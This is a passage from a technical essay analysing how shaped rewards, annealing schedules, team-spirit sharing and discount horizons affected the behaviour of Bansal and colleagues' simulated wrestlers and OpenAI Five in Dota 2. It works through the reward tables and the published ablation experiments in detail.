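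Once α reaches 0, the best time to end the match depends on who is stronger. With γ below 1, a wrestler that expects to win gains by finishing soon, so stronger wrestlers have a reason to stop waiting. A wrestler that expects to lose gains by delaying the defeat. The rewards favoured this behaviour, but the agents may not have learned it. A beginner that can't yet stand couldn't benefit from an attack at step 100, and for it the early reward did what Bansal and colleagues wanted.

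### Payments for style that never faded

The competition reward is sparse in that it comes only once per match, but in two of the games it depends on more than who won. The defender gets extra reward for touching the ball and for standing at the end, and the blocker's reward depends on being upright. These terms are not part of the exploration reward, so α never reduced them, and they grew to full weight as the exploration reward disappeared. Bansal and colleagues say they added the defender's extra rewards because these made the defending look more realistic.

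The size of these payments gives an idea of how much defending a defender would sacrifice for them. Suppose it touches the ball whenever it makes a save. A save on its feet then pays 2000, a save that leaves it on the ground 1500, and a goal against it −1000. Staying upright is the better policy if

2000q − 1000(1 − q) > 1500d − 1000(1 − d),

where q is its save rate when it stays upright and d its save rate when it dives. This simplifies to q > (5/6)d. A defender that could save 90% of shots by diving would earn just as much by saving 75% on its feet.

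The blocker loses more by falling. It earns 1000 for stopping the runner while standing, 0 for stopping it from the ground and −1000 for failing. Staying upright therefore earns more on average whenever it stops more than half as many runners as throwing itself down would. Because the final reward still favored standing, trained blockers and defenders that stay on their feet are poor evidence that the early standing bonus had a lasting effect. In sumo, by contrast, the rules themselves penalize falling.

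Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents with a reward only for the result, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. In You Shall Not Pass, their blocker never stood up, yet it beat a released runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the released blocker. It won by confusing the runner, whose policy stayed fixed, so it was not a better blocker in general. The two blockers rank in opposite orders under the two reward schemes. Under the original scheme, ignoring discounting, the new blocker would get 0 for each win, because it was on the ground, and −1000 for each loss, an average of 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1000 = −140 points a game. The released blocker would average 0.47 × 1000 − 0.53 × 1000 = −60 if it was standing after every win.

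## What OpenAI Five was rewarded for, and what changed during training

By the published account, OpenAI Five kept its hand-made rewards for gold, kills and towers throughout training, with no counterpart to the wrestlers' α. Berner and colleagues write that they constructed the reward once, at the start of the project, based on the team's familiarity with the game, and made only minor tweaks when new versions of Dota 2 came out. Four other settings followed a schedule: team spirit (the share of a hero's reward that is replaced by the team's average), the horizon, the entropy bonus, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

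The one known departure from this account came in August 2018, after the agents lost their first match at The International, the game's yearly championship. In The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018), Filip Wolski of OpenAI explains that the team then lowered the intermediate rewards, such as those for kills and gold, hoping the agents would concentrate on winning. The agents lost again the next day. Berner and colleagues' log of the run omits small changes to the reward weights, so it is unclear whether the cut lasted beyond the tournament. At the time, the run was completing roughly 900 training iterations a day, out of more than 220,000 in all, so a cut that lasted only a few days would have affected very little of the training.

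### What earned a reward

A team wins by destroying the enemy's Ancient, a building guarded by towers and barracks. Heroes grow stronger by gaining experience and by buying items with gold, much of which comes from killing enemy heroes and "creeps", the small computer-controlled units. Only the hero that strikes the final blow on a creep, called a last hit, collects its gold. A hero can also kill a creep of its own side to keep the enemy from profiting, which is called a deny.

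Berner and colleagues list these rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Enemy Ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | Every hero |
| Barracks | 6 each | Every hero |
| Towers, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero |
| Shrine (a building that heals heroes) | 2.25 | Every hero |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | Every hero |
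| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero |
| Losing the courier, a unit that delivers items | −2 | Every hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | The hero alone |
| Gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | The hero alone |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per unit | The hero alone |
| Health, from zero to full | 2 | The hero alone |
| Mana (the energy for spells), from zero to full | 0.75 | The hero alone |
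| Last hit | −0.16 | The hero alone |
| Deny | 0.15 | The hero alone |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero alone |
| Dying | −1 | The hero alone |
| Straying from an assigned part of the map | −0.15 per second | The hero alone |

Two thirds of the reward for a tower, shrine or barracks comes gradually as the building loses health, and the last third comes when it is destroyed. The reward for a hero's own health changes faster near death. Dropping from full health to three quarters lowers it by 0.25, while dropping from one quarter to zero lowers it by 0.93, in addition to the −1 for dying.

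OpenAI Five received negative rewards for last hits and kills, although both are good play, because they also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience. Those are worth 1.8 and 0.4, and the −0.6 for the kill reduces the total to 1.6. Berner and colleagues put the net reward for a last hit at about 0.4, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56 before the −0.16 is applied. Counting gold alone, the net reward would in principle be negative for a kill that brings less than 100 gold or a last hit that brings less than 27.

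OpenAI had published an earlier version of the reward in 2018. The two versions look further apart than they are. In the earlier one, a standing building contributed a score of

weight × (1 + 2 × fraction of health left),

and heroes received the change in the score from one moment to the next. A second-tier tower had a weight of 1, so it went from 3 at full health to 1 at the brink of collapse and then to 0, which is the same 3 points in the same proportions. The other buildings match too. The Ancient had a weight of 2.5, and with a further 2.5 for winning, destroying it from full health was worth 10, as it is in the later table.

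Some differences are real. In 2018 a deny earned 0.2 and the penalty for straying was 0.02, while both were later set to 0.15. The earlier version also had no reward for the Aegis, for spending gold or for keeping the courier alive. Changes to the game explain the missing Aegis and courier rewards. The June 2018 agents did not yet play with Roshan, the monster that drops the Aegis, and each hero had a courier that could not be killed. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the team switched to one mortal courier per side only days before the tournament. Rules as well as rewards can produce a playing style, and the same post attributes the agents' high-pressure style to the extra couriers, whose steady deliveries of healing items let heroes keep attacking.

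The last-hit reward changes sign, from +0.16 to −0.16. If the other weights and the value of a creep stayed the same, the total reward for a last hit would have fallen from about 0.72 to 0.4. Either the team changed the sign deliberately or one of the signs is a misprint. Berner and colleagues explain that the term reduces a reward that was already very high, which fits only the negative sign.

### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

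On its own, this reward would allow both teams to do well at once. All ten heroes could collect gold in separate parts of the map and put off fighting. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the average of the five enemies' rewards from each hero's reward, so that only a lead over the other team counted. If every hero on the map gains 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero.

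The subtraction also rewarded heroes for blocking the other team's gains, without a separate reward for doing so. When a second-tier tower falls, each attacker gets 3 and each defender loses 3, so defending a tower is worth as much as taking one. A hero's personal gains affect each enemy less. If one hero picks up 100 gold, it earns 0.6 and each enemy loses 0.12, a fifth as much, because the subtraction averages the gain over five heroes. Each enemy therefore has some reason to interfere with the hero's farming, though a weaker one than the hero has to farm.

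After the subtraction, each winner receives +5 for the win and each loser receives −5. This makes the shaped game zero-sum between the teams, like the real game, but a team can still earn more reward by giving up some chance of winning for a large enough lead in gold.

### The clock

How large that lead has to be depends on the time. Heroes become far more powerful over a game, and late on they kill in one stroke groups of creeps that they could hardly scratch at the start. Gold and kills therefore pile up towards the end. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction the learning procedure would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. So they multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

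0.6^(T/10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and 0.13 after 40.

Since the win kept its full value of 5, its worth in gold rose steadily during a game, from 5/0.006 ≈ 833 gold for each hero at the start to about 2,315 after 20 minutes and 6,430 after 40. These figures double if a win is compared with a loss, which gives a reward of −5. A single barracks has a higher weight than victory, but the factor makes its reward smaller than the win's from the fourth minute on, long before a barracks normally falls.

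In the 2018 version, the factor multiplied all rewards, including the win. If both descriptions are exact, this is the biggest difference between them. Under the 2018 rule, destroying the Ancient and winning was worth 10/0.006 ≈ 1,667 gold at any minute. Under the later rule, which exempted the win, it was worth 1,667 gold at the start and about 7,260 at minute 40. The exemption made winning count for much more late in the game, relative to the other rewards, without changing the weight of any hand-made reward.

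### Team spirit

The gold, experience and kills that one hero collects are hard for its teammates to learn from. Yet a team whose members care only about their own gold plays badly as a team. OpenAI dealt with this through team spirit, written τ (tau). If hero i earns a raw reward ρᵢ and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five split everything equally. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn 0, so that ρ̄ = 0.2:

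| Team spirit | The earner keeps | Each teammate gets | Giving up a reward pays if a teammate gains more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 21 times as much |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 times |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 times |
| 0.97 | 0.224 | 0.194 | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | the same amount |

The last column is the earner's share divided by a teammate's. At the low settings, a hero that leaves a creep for a stronger teammate nearly always gives up reward.

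Sharing has no effect on the rewards that already go to everyone. A tower or a win pays each hero in full whatever τ is. As τ rises, a hero's own gold therefore loses value against the team's objectives. At the start of a game, a second-tier tower is worth as much to a hero as 658 of its own gold when τ = 0.3, and as much as 2,500 when τ = 1. (If all five heroes gain gold together, the exchange rate is 500 each at any τ.)

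When OpenAI announced the system in June 2018, Irpan, an outside researcher, wrote on his blog that team spirit was the only direct encouragement for teamwork, and that he was struck that a single number was enough. On reflection he was less surprised, because every hero sees its teammates' positions, health and spells and can work out what they are doing. Team spirit was not quite the only encouragement, since heroes shared the rewards for buildings and victory even at τ = 0.

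Why not start at 1, if, as Berner and colleagues write, τ = 1 is what they ultimately cared about? Their answer is that a low setting reduces the variance of the gradient early in training, so each hero gets a clearer signal about its own fighting and farming. A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Assume that the five heroes' raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and leave the enemy's aside. A hero's action then affects its final reward in proportion to 1 − 0.8τ, while each teammate adds unrelated noise in proportion to 0.2τ. To detect the effect of an action with the same confidence, the hero needs more games than it would at τ = 0, by a factor of

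[(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(0.2τ)²] / (1 − 0.8τ)².

This comes to 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.8 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1. A team spirit of 0.3 barely increases the experience a beginner needs, while full sharing multiplies it by five. Heroes that fight side by side do not have independent rewards, so the true increase is probably different, but OpenAI's own small test also found that low settings learned fastest at the very start.

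### The schedules

Published figures for the schedules differ, partly because they describe different training runs.

| Setting | System of June 2018 | OpenAI Five, 2018–19 | Rerun, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | 0.2 → 0.97 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| Horizon | 67 → 443 seconds | 60 → 840 seconds | 180 → 360 seconds |
| Entropy coefficient | not published | 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.01 → 0.001 |
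| Learning rate | not published | varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005 → 0.000005 |

OpenAI's June 2018 post gave a rounder range for team spirit, from 0 to 1. Instead of the horizon, it gave the discount factor γ, which rose from 0.998 to 0.9997, equivalent to the 67 and 443 seconds in the table. The post described the system as of June 6. The long run that beat the world champions began on June 30, according to Berner and colleagues, though OpenAI (2018) dated the parameters of its August team from June 9. Both dates are after June 6, so the team spirit values of 0.97 and 1.0 need not contradict each other.

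The schedule of the long run was partly improvised. The team changed settings when progress levelled off, tried experiments inside the run because separate ones would have cost too much, and reversed some of them. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the settings were the best available. They do not say when they changed team spirit, but they write that it had reached 1 before they added an item called the Divine Rapier, which was on November 28, 2018, according to their log. The heroes therefore shared all their rewards equally for at least the last four and a half months of the project.

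Rerun has a cleaner timetable, with one change at a time:

| Day | Iteration | TrueSkill | Change that began then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none: team spirit 0.3, horizon 180 seconds |
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | team spirit to 0.8 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | horizon to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | entropy coefficient to 0.001 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | learning rate to 0.000005 |

Each change took one to two days. The team had planned to move on to a team spirit of 1, a horizon of 840 seconds and a still lower learning rate, but they stopped once Rerun overtook the original agent. Rerun, the stronger agent, therefore never trained with fully shared rewards.

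Both OpenAI systems changed the reward's balance while the agents were still learning, but the order of Rerun's changes left its agent room to adapt. The entropy coefficient, the weight on the entropy bonus, kept its full value for 20 days after team spirit began to rise and 13 days after the horizon did, so the agent was still trying unusual actions when the incentives changed. The wrestlers had no entropy bonus. Rerun's learning rate was later cut to a tenth of its old value, which makes established behavior slower to change, but by then team spirit and the horizon had long been at their final values.

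### Why a longer horizon matters

An agent with a short horizon has to rely on gold and towers because the win counts for very little until it is close. A reward t seconds ahead counts for about e^(−t/H) of its value, where H is the horizon in seconds. Suppose a hero is at minute 20 and its team is certain to win at minute 30. With a horizon of 60 seconds, the win is worth 0.0002 to the hero now, less than one gold. With 180 seconds, it is worth 0.18, the same as 83 gold earned at that point in the game. With 360 seconds it is worth 437 gold, and with 840 seconds it is worth 1,133 gold.

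So for an agent with a 180-second horizon, 100 gold now is worth more than a victory ten minutes away. The agent can still play well, because towers and gold help it win and bring rewards sooner than victory does. These rewards stand in for a victory too distant for the agent to take into account, so it needs them less as its horizon grows.

The time factor strengthens this effect. It multiplies the rewards for gold and towers by 0.6 every 10 minutes, which acts as a second discount with a horizon of about 1,175 seconds. With the final discount horizon of 840 seconds, future gold has an effective horizon of only about 490 seconds, while the win keeps the full 840. Lengthening the horizon therefore favours the win over distant gold as well as over immediate gold.

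A longer horizon also has a drawback, because it reduces the penalty for delaying a win that is already within reach. If a hero waits five minutes to finish the game, it loses 4.06 of the win's 5 points with a 180-second horizon but only 1.50 with an 840-second horizon. At minute 20, a lead of about 700 extra gold per hero makes up for the 1.50-point loss, if the wait does not endanger the win.

Training did not begin with a long horizon partly because Berner and colleagues expected only skilled agents to plan far ahead. They therefore tested longer horizons by resuming the training of an agent that already played well with a horizon of 180 seconds. Lengthening the horizon, up to 6 to 12 minutes, raised its win rate against the version it started from, with diminishing gains. Another reason is that the method for estimating each action's advantage was set so that actual rewards counted directly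 only within about 20 steps, or under three seconds of play. Later rewards affected the policy only through the agent's own forecast of future reward. A beginner can soon learn to predict gold from a weakened creep, but its forecast of a victory half an hour away is nearly useless.

### How far this is from potential-based shaping

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward "loosely" on the potential-based form of Ng and colleagues and acknowledge that its guarantees "do not apply here". The reward does resemble that form, because it depends on changes in measures of the current situation: a hero's health, its mana and the health of buildings. A hero that heals and is wounded again loses most of the reward it gained, so it gets almost nothing from rapid cycles like those that trapped the simulated bicycle.

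But the payments are plain differences, without the discount factor that the proof needs. The two forms are related by

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the safe form. The last term adds a small reward at every step for having a high score, and it can change which play is best. A hero that heals from half health to full earns 0.56. If it loses that health a minute later, the penalty is also 0.56, but a 180-second horizon discounts it to 0.40, so the hero ends up 0.16 ahead of one that stayed at half health. The safe form would give neither hero an advantage. The theorem also requires the scores to return to zero at the end of a game, but they don't, so a team keeps the reward for whatever lead it has when the Ancient falls.

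The reward for gold departs further from the safe form. If the score were the gold a hero holds, buying an item would lower it, but OpenAI's reward function adds reward when a hero gains gold and subtracts nothing when the hero spends or loses it. Using the total gold earned so far as the score would not restore the safe form, even if that total were part of the state, because the total never falls and so is highest at the end of the game, when the score should be zero. In practice, gold and denies each earn a simple bonus, and dying incurs a simple penalty.

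The time factor also breaks the form. Devlin and Kudenko's result allows a potential to shrink over time, but only if the shrinking weight multiplies the score. OpenAI's weight multiplies the change in the score. Suppose a hero earns 1,000 gold in the first seconds, for a reward of 6. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the hero would lose 3.84 of that reward, before discounting, as the weight fell to 0.36 over the next 20 minutes, and would lose the rest by the end of the game. Under OpenAI's rule, the hero keeps all 6. This gives early gold a lasting advantage, in line with the designers' wish to make the opening matter.

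Team spirit (τ) and the subtraction of the enemy's average reward only mix the heroes' rewards in fixed proportions, and a mixture of potentials is also a potential. Sharing leaves the reward for winning unchanged because every hero on a team receives the same amount. If each hero's raw reward had been potential-based, OpenAI could therefore have raised τ at any speed without changing the game's equilibria. The raw rewards were not potential-based, so each step in raising τ from 0.3 to 1 changed the best way to play, for instance whether a hero should take a creep's gold or leave it to a teammate who could use it better.

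## Experiments that removed or kept the extra rewards

A hand-made reward can be absent from the start, present for a while, or present for the whole of training. Training the same agent in all three ways would show what a temporary reward does, but neither OpenAI project did so:

| | No extra reward | Extra reward for a while | Extra reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrestling and shootout** | Failed, by the builders' account; no results shown | Main agents | Comparison agents |
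| **Dota 2** | Small test runs | No run | Main agents |

The wrestling experiments therefore compare removing the reward with keeping it, while the Dota 2 experiments compare keeping it with never having it.

### Wrestlers that kept the early reward

Bansal and colleagues trained a second group of agents without annealing, giving them the full exploration reward at every step and the full competition reward at the end of each match. At intervals during training, the researchers played this group against the annealed agents and measured the win rate over 800 games. They did this in sumo with humanoids, in sumo with ants, and in Kick and Defend, where they tested an annealed kicker against a constant-reward defender and a constant-reward kicker against an annealed defender. They did not run the comparison in Run to Goal or You Shall Not Pass.

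The paper's text reports only that the annealed agents won "by a margin", without giving its size. Over 800 games, chance moves a measured win rate by more than about 3.5 percentage points only one time in 20, so luck in the matches is a minor concern. Luck in training is a bigger concern, because Bansal and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each kind of agent, and they note that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. They also found that agents trained for a very long time did well against familiar opponents and badly against opponents from other runs. Both groups faced unfamiliar opponents here, so this should not favour either on average. The annealed agents also won in both games, which makes a fluke less likely.

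In sumo, the constant-reward agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, which is the behaviour the exploration reward encourages. This fits the earlier estimate that, with both rewards at full weight, attacking early is worthwhile for a humanoid only if it has about an 87% chance of winning. Keeping the exploration reward should have harmed ants less, but the paper does not discuss ants and humanoids separately.

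In Kick and Defend, the defender trained with a constant extra reward learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with an annealed extra reward easily beat this kicker.

This habit comes from the kicker's penalties for its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. When the ball is directly between the kicker and the goal, the two distances add up to the kicker's own distance from the goal. A straight kick therefore leaves the total penalty unchanged, and only walking forward reduces it. An angled kick, which is better for beating a defender, increases it. If the ball ends up 4 units ahead of the kicker and 3 units to the side, it is 5 units away but only 4 units nearer the goal, so the kicker loses an extra point at every step until it catches up. The +1000 for a goal could outweigh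 this loss, but the kicker has to score often enough to learn that.

The constant-reward agents also needed more samples to learn, even though the extra reward was meant to speed up learning. Perhaps it helped at first but hindered learning once the agents could stand and walk. Bansal and colleagues cite a similar single-agent result, in which Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) got better returns by optimizing a sparse reward than a hand-made dense one.

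Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour came mostly from competition and not from the exploration reward. They argue that no reward term rewarded most of the complex behaviours, and that agents that kept the dense reward played worse. The second argument is good evidence that removing the reward mattered, because the annealed agents learned to do more than what it rewarded. It is weak evidence that the reward left no trace. Every agent in the comparison started with the same exploration reward, so a habit that all of them picked up from it would not show up as a difference between the groups. Finding such a habit would have required varying the early reward, for example by dropping the term for distance from the centre in one group, then fading it out in both groups and comparing how they fought. The researchers published no such test.

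At the start of training, the annealed agents received nothing for winning, while the constant-reward agents received the full 1000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fading out the dense reward from the effect of bringing in the competition reward late. The paper didn't test anything in between, such as a longer annealing schedule or a small permanent dense reward.

### Two gaps in the wrestling evidence

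Bansal and colleagues claim that the exploration reward was crucial, but they show no run without it. The claim is easy to believe for humanoids, which fall over almost at once, but less obvious for ants in sumo. In discussing a different experiment, they suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a good opponent. If so, matches between random ants probably end in some real wins, and the competition reward alone might have been enough to learn from, if slowly.

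The experiment comparing ways of choosing past opponents also has some bearing on whether the dense-reward phase has lasting effects. Wrestlers that practised against all past versions kept meeting copies from the dense-reward phase, which made up about 17% of the pool at iteration 3,000 and 8% at iteration 6,000. Wrestlers that practised against only the newer half of past versions soon stopped meeting them. Among humanoids, the newer-half group won 73% of its matches against the all-versions group and lost 16%. Among ants, the all-versions group did better, winning 49% and losing 33%.

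So old opponents can help or hurt training a lot. But practising against the newer half removes every old copy, whatever reward it trained on, so the difference may not come from the extra rewards. Bansal and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the earliest humanoids lose within a few steps and an agent learns nothing from playing them.

### Dota 2 from the result alone

OpenAI trained Dota 2 agents on wins and losses alone at least twice, first in the one-against-one version of the game. OpenAI reported that this agent learned about ten times more slowly than with hand-made rewards and levelled off for a while in the middle of training, whereas progress was usually smooth. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while the best one-against-one agent with hand-made rewards reached 90. (These ratings are on a different scale from those of the five-player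 agents.) The two agents may not have had the same amount of training, so the 20-point gap is not a reliable measure of the rewards' effect.

The second test used the full five-player game at small scale. Berner and colleagues removed all the partial rewards and left only the win or loss. To their surprise, the agent still reached a TrueSkill of 155. The hand-written script that could beat beginners has a rating of 100 in one part of the paper and 105 in another, so the agent was at least 50 points ahead and beat it consistently. The agent learned much less efficiently than those trained with the shaped reward, which passed 175 in about a week in the team's small runs.

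Berner and colleagues also watched the win-only agent play. It was less effective than the shaped agent at the start of the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. This is what one would expect if the agent learns only from the result. Late in a game, a fight often decides the match within minutes, so the agent gets a clear signal. Collecting gold efficiently in the third minute has only a small effect on a result half an hour later, and the many decisions in between obscure it. The hand-made reward for gold rewards that skill immediately. However, the contrast between early and late play is an impression from watching games, and the team did not measure the two phases separately.

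The test changed the horizon as well as the reward. The win-only agent had a horizon of one hour, and the shaped agent had one of 180 seconds. The win-only agent needed the longer horizon to get any signal early in the game, but a long horizon also makes learning harder at the start of training, so it could account for some of the difference in results. Berner and colleagues do not report a run with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon, which would have shown how much the longer horizon hinders learning.

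Training on wins alone also changes how the heroes share reward. Every hero on a team receives the same reward for a win, so an agent that gets only that reward is in effect training with a team spirit of 1 from its first game. By the rough estimate above, full sharing multiplies the experience a hero needs by about five, while the shaped agent's setting of 0.3 barely increases it. The win-only agent's slow learning therefore has at least three possible causes: rare rewards, a long horizon, and the difficulty of telling which of the five heroes earned the win.

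### Removing one reward at a time

Other tests in the Dota 2 project removed a single reward, such as the penalty for straying from an assigned part of the map. At some point in the project, the heroes had come to prefer moving as a group of five along one lane (one of the three paths between the bases) and fighting whoever came. This earned more in the short term but gave up the gold and experience on the other two lanes, a larger version of the grouping-up trap in the two-player table above. Berner and colleagues then randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes in each training game and penalized it for leaving them. OpenAI explained in 2018 that the penalty applied only up to a randomly chosen time in the game.

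The team later trained agents with and without these assignments, found only a small difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The improved system may have learned to avoid the trap without help, or the test may have been too short for the trap to appear.

Creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down so that the fighting takes place closer to its own side, gives a similar hint. The one-against-one agent learned it with a special reward. According to OpenAI, a two-against-two agent that a team member left training while he was on holiday then learned it without one. The comparison was unplanned and the agents were playing different versions of the game, so it shows only that the special reward was not essential to learning the technique. Other behaviours that seem to come from a particular reward may also have appeared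 without it.

Berner and colleagues believe that training missed an improvement to the agent because the shaped reward was about the same with or without it. Early on, the team had tried choosing the team spirit at random from four values in each game and telling the agent which one applied through a set of 128 learned numbers. They soon dropped the idea but left the numbers in the network because their tools could not easily remove parts of it. Much later, a team member found the improvement by accident when he or she replaced the numbers with zeros while looking for a bug. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the original version. The team does not know why zeros helped when changes in other random directions always made the agent worse.

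Each hero receives a reward of 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds 0.5 to its average reward for the result. At minute 20, a hero receives the same 0.5 for collecting about 230 gold. An agent that won more often but collected slightly less gold would therefore have received no more reward in training.

### How much reward to share

Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with different fixed values of team spirit and compared how quickly they improved. The baseline had a team spirit of 0.3. They measured speedup, which is the number of network versions the baseline needed to reach a given TrueSkill divided by the number the test agent needed. A speedup of 2 means the test agent needed half as many versions.

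Below a TrueSkill of 125, the agent with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest, but at 150 and 175 the agent with 0.5 was ahead. This agrees with OpenAI's reason for starting low. It also agrees with the rough estimate above that a hero with a team spirit of 0.5 needs only about 11% more experience than one with 0. Once heroes have learned basic skills, the extra experience may be justified because a higher team spirit makes cooperation worthwhile.

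Berner and colleagues hypothesized that a team spirit of 1 would be best later in training, but the experiment cannot test this because its ratings stop at 175. Rerun began raising its team spirit only at a rating of 210, and OpenAI Five finished above 250. All the evidence favoring low team spirit therefore comes from a stage of training in which the main agents also had a low setting.

The team spirit test was also small. It seems to have used the same setup as the team's short tests, which lasted about a week and used 122,880 time steps per batch, an eighth of Rerun's 983,040. Low sharing helps by reducing noise in the gradient, but a larger batch already averages out much of that noise, so higher sharing may have caught up sooner at full scale.

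To find out how much results varied by chance, the team trained the baseline four times with identical settings. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, but with only four runs, the usual statistical formula shows that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The team lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

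Experiments with a fixed level of team spirit also provide little evidence about the effect of changing it during training. OpenAI wanted to know whether agents that start out selfish and later share all rewards end up as good as possible. Testing that would have required raising team spirit in some runs but not others, then training all of them for much longer than a week.

### What Rerun's victory shows

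Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of their games, though its team spirit never went above 0.8. This result alone doesn't show that some selfishness is good for the team, or even that full sharing was a mistake.

But the two agents differed in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the extra rewards. OpenAI trained Rerun to check a technique it called surgery, in which engineers transfer a trained network to a changed game or architecture without starting over. OpenAI Five had been through more than twenty such operations. It grew from about 43 million parameters to about 157 million in August 2018, and it had to adapt to new items, new actions and three major updates of Dota 2, the last of them 17 days before the run ended. Rerun had the final network, the final rules and a tidier schedule from its first day, so it had trained entirely under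 the rules used in the games between the two agents. Berner and colleagues took the result as a sign that long training with repeated surgery levels off at a lower skill than training from scratch.

Other differences make it even harder to compare the team spirit settings. Rerun's horizon and learning rate also stopped short of OpenAI Five's final values, and Rerun used less than a fifth of the computing power. Rerun would probably have won whether a team spirit of 1 was better or worse than 0.8.

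Rerun gained 22 points in the 8,000 iterations after its team spirit started to rise, compared with 210 in the 15,000 iterations before that. Its progress was bound to slow as it got stronger, and the team did not keep a copy training at 0.3 for comparison, so these gains don't show what effect raising team spirit had.

A problem with one item suggests that the level of reward sharing can have unexpected effects. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where an ally or an enemy can pick it up. Berner and colleagues found that Rerun's reward and TrueSkill fell as its heroes started to use the Rapier, and that TrueSkill kept rising when they repeated the experiment with the item banned. OpenAI Five, the original agent, had not had this trouble. They guess that the Rapier makes the reward in a game more variable, which stops the agent from learning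 to predict it, and that OpenAI Five avoided the problem because its team spirit had already reached 1 when the item was introduced. At that level teammates share rewards fully, so a hero's reward doesn't depend on which of them benefits from the item. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by introducing the Rapier at different levels of team spirit.

### Why keeping the reward hurt the wrestlers

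The wrestlers that kept their dense reward lost to those that didn't, while OpenAI Five kept its hand-made rewards and beat the world champions. This is probably partly because the two reward schemes treat inactivity differently. A humanoid wrestler that stays on its feet for a full match collects almost as much reward as it would get for winning, and both wrestlers can do this at once. A Dota 2 hero that waits in its base at full health gets no reward for being there, because OpenAI rewarded events and changes. It even loses reward as the enemy team collects gold, so the two teams cannot both come out ahead.

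The size of the hand-made rewards relative to a win is only a partial explanation. To reach the enemy Ancient in Dota 2, a team has to destroy at least one tower in each of the three outer tiers and both towers in the innermost one. Destroying these towers and depleting the Ancient's health is worth 19.25 points to each hero before the time factor, compared with 5 for the win. If the towers and the Ancient all fell at minute 30, the time factor would reduce the 19.25 points to about 4.2, still close to the value of winning. Hand-made rewards were therefore a large part of what an agent could earn, but it earned many of them by doing things a team has to do to win, whereas the wrestlers' bonus rewarded them for making the match last.

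Rewards for gold and kills are less closely tied to winning, and OpenAI had no control group to measure any harm they did. The wrestling result, by contrast, comes from agents that differed only in their reward schedule. The victory over the champions shows that an agent with permanent hand-made rewards can play extremely well, but it might have played even better if those rewards had been removed halfway through training.

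The project never ran that test at full scale. The closest it came was cutting the rewards for kills and gold between the two matches at The International in August 2018, a change Wolski described to The Register. The team was also changing the learning rate during those days, looking for what Berner and colleagues call "high-variance options" that might bring a surprise improvement. They write that people under time pressure are not the best judges of such settings. Because so many things changed at once and the only result was one more defeat, the cut provides almost no evidence of what removing the rewards would have done.

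OpenAI could have run a proper version of this experiment with its existing methods. As in its test of longer horizons, the team could have resumed training from a skilled agent. One copy would have had every reward except the win faded out, while another continued as before, and the two would then have played each other. Both copies would have needed a horizon longer than the 180 seconds used in most of the small tests, because at 180 seconds a win ten minutes away counts for very little.

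## What the finished agents' play shows of their early rewards

OpenAI never trained a Dota 2 agent whose hand-made rewards faded out, so the remaining evidence is how its agents played. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously and "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they do not say which reward produced which habit. The rewards for gold, kills and towers stayed until the end of training, so any tendency to fight in the finished agent may come from a reward it was still receiving. A habit can be evidence of an early setting's effect only if that setting later changed, as team spirit and the horizon did.

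### Group fights and quick wins

Early in training, the agents preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. According to Berner and colleagues, they often won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but they had no way to recover if they fell behind, and their losses often took more than 45 minutes. The paper's list of matches against human teams fits this description:

| Matches | Result | Games | Average length | Range |
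|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | Won | 7 | 22 minutes | 15 to 32 |
| June to August 2018 | Lost | 5 | 44 minutes | 36 to 52 |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | Won | 12 | 31 minutes | 17 to 49 |

In the first period, every game the agents lost was longer than any game they won. Some of this comes from the opponents, because weak teams lose quickly (five of the seven beaten teams surrendered) and strong ones hold out. But the pattern also held against a single opponent: the professional players of Team Secret lost to the agents in 17 minutes on August 9, 2018 and beat them in 49 and 39 minutes on the same day.

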